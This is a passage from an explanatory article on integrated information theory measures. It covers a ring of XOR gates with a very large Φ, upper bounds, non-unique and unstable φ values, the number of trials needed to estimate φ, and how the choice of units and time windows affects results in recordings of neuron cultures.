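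### A ring of XOR gates

These examples use older measures, and neither Aaronson nor Tononi proved what happens under the current version of the theory, from 2023. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) proved that certain rings of binary units satisfy all of that version's postulates. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. The ring must have at least eight units, and their number must not be divisible by three.

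Mayeux proved that the whole ring is a complex in every state, because φ is at least 4 ibits for the ring and below 4 for every smaller set of units. He also proved that when all the units are on, Φ exceeds 2.6 × 10⁷ ibits for 20 units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ for 40. He checked both theorems in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. To his knowledge, nobody had previously proved a lower bound for Φ in systems of growing size.

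#### Why the whole ring wins

An XOR gate changes its output whenever any one of its inputs changes, so randomising one input makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. When all the units are on, the loss from a cut is therefore 1 ibit for every unit that loses an input.

In a ring of 20 units, removing all the inputs to one unit loses 1 ibit and severs 19 possible connections, a loss of about 0.053 ibits per connection. Cutting the ring into three arcs can damage as few as four units while severing more than 200 possible connections, which loses less than 0.02 ibits per connection. Mayeux proved that no cut that damages three or fewer units loses less per possible connection, so the minimum partition loses at least 4 ibits.

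In a smaller set, the missing units leave a gap in the ring. A cut beside the gap can divide the set into two roughly equal groups while damaging only one unit, which keeps φ below 4. The result depends on the correction for size, because the smallest total loss in the full ring is just 1 ibit.

#### Why Φ is so large

As the ring gets longer, Φ grows enormously but φ stays below 8 ibits. The difference comes from the number of relations. Mayeux proved that every run of three or more neighbouring units forms a distinction. In a ring of 20, his proof uses 81 runs that all include the same unit. Any two or more of these runs form a relation, giving about 2.4 × 10²⁴ relations. The published lower limit is very cautious because it reduces the 81 runs to 50 and gives each relation a minute value.

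Almost all of Φ comes from counting overlaps among runs that follow the same rule, and little comes from the distinctions themselves. If the pattern Mayeux found in smaller rings continues, a ring of 20 has 341 distinctions with a total value of only 189 ibits.

The ring also shows that a one-dimensional arrangement can have an astronomically large Φ, which the current theory uses for the amount of consciousness. This reverses a conclusion from the exchange over grids, in which Aaronson noted that a line of gates scores low, although the ring's φ does stay low as it grows.

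C_N, by contrast, is zero for this ring. No two states lead to the same next state, so if the ring starts in a random state, all states remain equally likely and the units are independent at every moment. If all the units start on, they stay on forever, because three is an odd number. Mayeux proved the huge Φ for this all-on state, even though a recording of the ring would show no change.

#### Does the 2026 refinement exclude it?

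The ring is deterministic, so under the 2026 refinement its φ is zero and it is no longer a complex, at least when the analyst treats each gate as a unit. The same applies to Aaronson's circuits. The refinement excludes these systems because they are perfectly reliable, and it does not rule out simple wiring itself.

If each unit in the ring of 20 follows the rule 95% of the time, all 20 are correct together with probability 0.36, and intrinsic differentiation is 1.48 ibits. A unit that loses an input is correct only 50% of the time, so a cut that damages four units loses 0.36 × 4 × log₂(0.95/0.5), or about 1.3 ibits. The noisy ring therefore has a φ of at least 1.3 ibits, more than the 1-ibit limit for rings in which each unit copies just one other.

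### How high can φ and Φ go?

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, calculated limits for systems of any design. For n binary units, φ can't exceed n(n − 1) ibits, which is the largest number of connections a cut can sever. Φ can't grow faster than n² × 2^(2ⁿ), because n units have 2ⁿ − 1 possible distinctions and any group of distinctions might form a relation.

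| Value for 20 units (ibits) | Mayeux's ring | Upper limit for any system |
|---|---|---|
| φ | At least 4 and below 8 | 380 |
| Φ | More than 2.6 × 10⁷ | About 10^315,655 |

The upper limit for Φ is far too high. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved that distinctions which share units can't all have their highest possible values. For example, if every unit perfectly copies its own previous state, each unit has a distinction worth 1 ibit, but no larger subset adds anything beyond its parts. The true maximum lies between the two columns. Mayeux first expected his ring to come much closer to the limit, but then found that only runs of neighbours form distinctions, so their number grows with the square of the ring's size instead of doubling with each added unit.

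Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also investigated which kinds of wiring favour a high Φ. For a given total value of the distinctions, the relations have the highest total value when distinctions that cover the same number of units have equal values. A regular grid can come close to this equality because the same pattern repeats everywhere, but random wiring can't. In their numerical tests, the distinctions had a higher total value in deterministic systems than in noisy ones. These results cover the structure inside a system, and the constructed examples need not be complexes.

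The two measures therefore favour very different systems. A random list of patterns can almost maximise C_N, while dense, repetitive wiring tends to produce high Φ. Neither kind of system has to be organised, if that means having parts with specialised functions that serve the whole.

### What a high score is good for

The ring of XOR gates is integrated as the theory defines it. Each gate's next state depends on all three of its inputs, and any cut that separates the ring damages some gate's response. The high score is therefore correct under the definition, but it does not show that the ring does anything sophisticated.

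A measure can also be useful within a limited group even if some artificial constructions score higher than every member. Weight helps doctors judge whether a child is growing normally, although a sack of sand can weigh more than any child. Similarly, φ or C_N might distinguish healthy from damaged brains, or trained from untrained networks, if researchers have independent evidence that the value tracks something important in that group. That link may not hold in other groups, so it wouldn't justify comparing a brain with a grid.

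This defence is weaker when someone selects systems for the score itself. Networks evolved only for a high score hardly improved at generating random numbers. A search that rewards Φ could likewise produce repetitive parity circuits, because they score high without having to perform any task.

A high C_N is easier to interpret when compared with the value for a random list with the same number of units and the same entropy. For 20 units with 10 bits of entropy, a random list would give 47 bits, and ten separate pairs could give 35. The weakest split would distinguish these two cases, because the mutual information across it is zero for the pairs.

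The two measures of integrated information, φ and Φ, need to be interpreted separately. A high φ means that no cut leaves the system nearly unchanged, at least by the theory's size-corrected standard. A high Φ may come mostly from the number of overlaps, so the number of distinctions and their total value are a better guide to how the system is built than Φ alone. In the ring of 20, a single short rule generates 341 distinctions with a total value of 189 ibits.

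## Does a network have one stable value that an experiment could find?

A network doesn't always have a single, stable value of φ or Φ that an experiment could find. Under the 2014 definition, ties in the calculation can give one small network dozens of values of Φ. The 2023 rules remove some of this ambiguity, but φ can still jump when the network changes very slightly, and measuring it near a jump can take millions of trials. C_N doesn't jump in this way, but like φ it depends on how the analyst divides and records the activity.

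### Eighty-three values for two gates

Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, calculated the 2014 version of Φ for an AND gate and an OR gate, each of which takes its own previous state and the other's as inputs. With both gates off, they found 83 different values that all satisfied the definition. One was zero, so the definition doesn't even determine whether the pair is integrated.

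The ambiguity comes from ties. For every subset of units, the analyst has to find the group of units whose previous state is most irreducibly constrained by that subset. If the AND gate is off, the two gates can't both have been on at the previous step. This constrains the past of the AND gate, of the OR gate and of the pair by the same irreducible amount, 1/6. But the three choices lead to different probabilities for the past. The probability that both gates had been on is 1/6 if the analyst chooses either gate alone, and zero if they choose the pair.

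The 2014 Φ measures how far such distributions move when the system is cut, so each choice can change the result. The intact pair has 81 combinations of tied choices and each of its two cuts has 9, which makes 81 × 9 × 2 = 1,458 comparisons. PyPhi reports only one value, and if the tied groups are the same size, it keeps the one it examined first.

Hanson and Walker checked for the same problem in ten small systems, most from published studies. Only one, a pair of units that copy each other, had a single Φ value. For three units from a model of cell division in yeast, the published Φ of 0.09 bits was one of 244 valid values between 0 and 0.83 bits. Three of the ten systems had both zero and positive values. The animat experiments used the same definition with deterministic gates, so ties may affect their results too, but Hanson and Walker didn't include them.

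Oizumi and colleagues had suggested choosing the largest tied group. This works for many networks of two-input gates, but it fails for three majority gates with three inputs each, because the tied groups can be the same size. Another proposal compares only the total value of all the subsets before and after the cut. For the AND and OR gates, that total is 5/12 both times, so Φ would be zero. Hanson and Walker reject this answer because disconnecting the two gates changes how they behave.

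### What the 2023 rules settle

The 2023 φ doesn't compare sets of distributions, so this kind of tie doesn't affect it. When cuts tie, the cut with the largest total loss is used, so any cuts that still tie have equal totals and give the same φ.

For the AND and OR gates with both off, these rules give exactly one value, zero. The AND gate will stay off whatever the OR gate does, so cutting the OR gate's influence on it loses nothing. But zero is the value that Hanson and Walker considered wrong for this pair.

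Ties between states can also make φ ambiguous. Two possible cause states can be equally strong but lose different amounts under the same cuts, so a further rule is needed to choose between them. Ties between groups of units can affect Φ as well. A distinction has the same value whichever tied group the analyst chooses, but its relations depend on which units that group contains.

### Small changes that make φ jump

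A unique value can still be unstable. He and colleagues give the example of four units that each compute the parity of the other three, with each unit correct 82.2% of the time.

| Connections cut | Number | Loss (ibits) | Loss per connection (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs to one unit | 3 | 0.328 | 0.109 |
| All inputs to all four units | 12 | 1.312 | 0.109 |

The cuts tie, so the analyst takes the one with the larger total loss. The upper limit from the 2026 refinement reduces that total to 1.13 ibits. If one unit's reliability falls by six millionths of a percentage point, cutting that unit's inputs then has the lowest loss per connection, and φ drops to 0.33 ibits. But even if the reliability falls by 0.01 percentage points, Φ changes by only 0.02% and the same four units still form the complex.

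The jump happens because the correction for size affects only the choice of cut. When the choice switches, the two cuts have equal losses per connection, but their total losses differ if they sever different numbers of connections. *Measuring Integrated Information* describes a similar rule for whole-minus-sum integrated information and stochastic interaction that uses entropy instead of the number of connections, so those measures could jump too.

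He and colleagues prove that φ can also jump without the unusual symmetry of four equally reliable units. In a second parity network, the units have different inputs and are correct 80.1%, 88.9%, 75.8% and 82.4% of the time. One cut removes the three connections into unit 3 from the other units and loses 0.267 ibits. Another removes ten connections, makes units 1, 3 and 4 behave like coin tosses, and loses 0.889 ibits. Both cuts lose 0.089 ibits per connection. φ is about 0.27 ibits if unit 3 becomes slightly less reliable and about 0.89 ibits if it becomes slightly more reliable.

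To find out how common jumps are, He and colleagues generated 400 random networks of four noisy units. In 317 of them, φ was above zero in at least one state. For each such state, they gradually changed the network's weights and biases along two random directions, with the largest changes typically about 0.2 per parameter. They found 849 jumps along these 1,976 paths, and 99% of the jumps changed φ by 25% to 100% of the larger of the values before and after the jump. A switch to a different cut caused 720 of the jumps. The other 129 came from a switch to a different cause or effect state, and all but one of these took φ to or from zero.

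Choosing the cut by its total loss would prevent the jumps between cuts, but only by giving up the correction for size.

### C_N has no jumps of this kind

C_N averages over all splits, so a small change can't switch the result from one split to another. It is a weighted sum of entropies, so it changes continuously with the probabilities of the system's states. If two units agree 90% of the time, C_N is 0.266 bits. Raising the agreement to 90.01% adds less than 0.0002 bits.

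A small change in wiring can still have a large effect on C_N if it changes the activity enough. Suppose two units copy each other perfectly and start either both on or both off, with equal probability. They stay that way forever, and C_N is 0.5 bits. If copying is only 99.99% reliable, errors eventually make all four joint states equally likely, and C_N falls to zero. This takes thousands of steps, so repeated recordings would show a gradual decline.

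### How many trials does a claim need?

So far the transition probabilities have been known exactly, but an experimenter has to estimate them. In each trial, the experimenter sets the units to a chosen state, lets the network update and records its new state. He and colleagues work out how many trials it takes to establish a claim such as "φ is above 0.5".

The answer depends on the information distance, D, from the real network to the nearest network for which the claim is false. For a given kind of trial,

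D = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the probability of each outcome in the real network and q is its probability in the rival network. D is the average evidence per trial against the rival. If the experimenter accepts a probability α of asserting a false claim, the average number of trials must be at least ln(1/α)/D, even with the best choice of trials. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3. If D is zero, the two networks produce identical results and no number of trials can separate them. This is the case for the matched recurrent and feed-forward pair when the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs.

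The number of trials needed rises quickly as the difference to be detected shrinks. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, D from a fair coin is 0.0201, so showing that it favours heads takes at least 149 tosses on average. If it lands heads 55% of the time, D is only 0.0050, and the minimum average rises to 598 tosses. Halving the coin's bias makes D about four times smaller because D is roughly proportional to the square of a small difference. The same is true of a network near a jump, so the number of trials grows as the inverse square of the network's distance from the jump.

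He and colleagues simulated this with the second parity network and the claim that φ is above 0.5 ibits. They set unit 3's reliability at different distances above the jump.

| Distance above the jump (percentage points) | φ − 0.5 (ibits) | Minimum average number of trials | Median number of trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.43 | 2,980 | 24,000 |
| 0.53 | 0.40 | 49,800 | 500,000 |
| 0.13 | 0.39 | 804,000 | 9.4 million |
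| 0.033 | 0.39 | 12.9 million | 176 million |

φ is well above 0.5 in every row, but this wide margin doesn't make a claim easy to establish, because an experiment must also rule out very similar networks on the other side of the jump, where φ is about 0.27.

He and colleagues then drew 6,000 versions of this network with random reliabilities between 76% and 86%. The claim was true for 5,241 of them, always by more than 0.12 ibits. But the 1% of these claims that needed the most trials required at least 880 times as many as the median claim. The share of claims that need more than a given number of trials roughly halves each time that number quadruples.

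A model that fits the data well can also give the wrong φ. In another test, He and colleagues fitted models to data from random networks and calculated φ from the fitted models. With 1,024 trials, φ was off by more than 20% in 16% of fits for excitatory networks and 54% of fits for networks with both excitation and inhibition. With 262,144 trials, the models' predictions were nearly perfect, but about 1% of fits were still off by more than 20%.

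### What one unrecorded unit does

These results assume that the experimenter records every unit. Suppose instead that the experimenter records only three of the four equally reliable parity units, after a single update. The units update independently, so the fourth unit's reliability doesn't affect the other three at that step. Its reliability could be anything from 50% to 100%, and φ anything from 0 to 1.13 ibits.

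A valid 95% interval must include the true φ at least 95% of the time, whichever network is the real one. Since the data are the same for the networks with the lowest and highest φ, the interval must include both values at least 90% of the time. These values differ by 1.13 ibits, so the interval's average width is at least 0.9 × 1.13, or 1.02 ibits, however many trials the experimenter runs. The highest possible φ for any four-unit system is 1.21 ibits, so the interval rules out very little. Without the exact tie among the four units, the minimum average width is 0.94 ibits, and in some networks whose recorded units differ in reliability, it is about 0.3.

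Waiting for a second update helps, because by then the hidden unit's errors have affected the other units. He and colleagues tested this on two networks that differed only in the hidden unit and had φ values 0.24 ibits apart. Recording three units after one update never showed which network had the higher φ, while recording all four always did. Recording three units after two updates also worked every time, but only with four times the budget.

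With two or more hidden units, recording for longer may not be enough. A unit's fidelity is 2p − 1, where p is its reliability. In parity networks where every unit reads all the others, no amount of recording from the other units can distinguish two sets of hidden units whose fidelities have the same product. For example, two hidden units that are correct 70% and 90% of the time produce the same recordings as two that are correct 75% and 82% of the time. Setting one hidden unit's state even once makes the recordings differ.

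Leaving units unrecorded also changes the measured C_N. If an experiment misses one unit of the four-unit parity system, the measured value falls from 1.5 bits to zero, because the other three units are independent.

### Certifying a lower limit

Near a jump, an experimenter can often establish that φ is at least some amount, even if they can't determine its exact value. The four equally reliable parity units have a φ of 1.13 ibits, and almost identical networks have a φ of 0.33. Estimated reliabilities are almost never exactly equal, so an estimate of φ is usually near 0.33 even when the true value is 1.13. In simulations with 65,536 trials, the average error was 0.80 ibits. But φ is above 0.31 for both kinds of network, and He and colleagues could certify this lower bound in all 256 simulated datasets on each side of the jump.

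To certify a claim, the experimenter compares two probabilities of the data. The first is an average over all possible networks, and the second is the probability under the best-fitting network for which the claim is false. The experimenter asserts the claim once the first probability is at least 20 times the second. The chance of asserting a false claim is then at most 5%, even if the experimenter checks after every trial and stops as soon as the result is favourable.

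Testing the claim directly also takes fewer trials than measuring the whole network first. In one parity network, with the wiring already known, about 53,000 trials gave a 95% chance of certifying that φ was above 1.004 ibits. Estimating every unit's reliability precisely enough to draw the same conclusion took about 260,000 trials.

A certified lower limit can be far below the true value. For the four equally reliable units, no valid method can have more than a 5% chance of certifying a limit above 0.33 ibits, because networks with a φ of 0.33 ibits can be arbitrarily similar to this one. The limit is useful for showing that no cut leaves the network intact, but it's a poor basis for comparing two networks.

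### Choosing units, time steps and thresholds

Even with perfect data, the result depends on what the analyst counts as a unit. Two independent copied pairs have a C_N of 1.67 bits when treated as four units. If the analyst treats each pair as one unit, the two units are independent and C_N is zero. If each unit instead combines one member from each pair, the two units always match and C_N is 1 bit.

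The value of φ depends on the time step. The two-unit loop with 75% reliable copying has a φ of 0.66 ibits from one step to the next. If the analyst looks only at every second step, each unit depends on its own earlier state and not on the other's, so φ is zero. At every third step, the units depend on each other again and φ is 0.11 ibits. The theory's rule is to use the scale with the highest φ, which in principle settles the choice of time step.

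Graded signals also need thresholds if the measure requires binary units, and *Measuring Integrated Information* notes that brain recordings have no natural division into discrete states. Two Gaussian signals with a correlation of 0.9 have a C_N of 0.60 bits. If the analyst counts each signal as on when it is above its average, the two units agree 85.6% of the time and C_N falls to 0.20 bits. With a threshold two standard deviations above the average, C_N can't exceed 0.08 bits, because both units are almost always off. One gene network in Hanson and Walker's survey had components with more than two levels, which could be converted to binary units in two ways. Hanson and Walker used the version that was much faster to analyse.

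In recordings of neurons, the time step and the threshold affect each other. Suppose a neuron fires at random, ten times a second on average, and the analyst counts it as on if it fires at least once in a time window. The neuron is on in about 1% of 1-millisecond windows and 47% of 64-millisecond windows, so its entropy per window rises from 0.08 bits to almost 1 bit.

Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, tested windows of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 milliseconds. They grew 12 cultures of neurons on electrode arrays and stimulated them in patterns that depended on two hidden signal sources. Over 100 sessions, the neurons' responses increasingly distinguished between the sources. The researchers calculated Φ_R for each pair of electrodes that responded selectively, linked the electrodes into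 a network weighted by these values, and looked for its weakest cuts. Like the pairwise ranking of attention heads, this substitute for φ can miss synergy among three or more units. The array could also record from at most 1,024 of its 26,400 electrodes at once, so many influences may have gone unrecorded.

For each session, Mayama and colleagues used the window that gave the highest value. Averaged across 27 experiments, this value rose in the early sessions and then fell or levelled off. They found a similar rise and fall when they used each window alone, so the pattern doesn't depend on switching windows between sessions. The size of the value is less certain, because the highest of seven noisy estimates tends to be too high.
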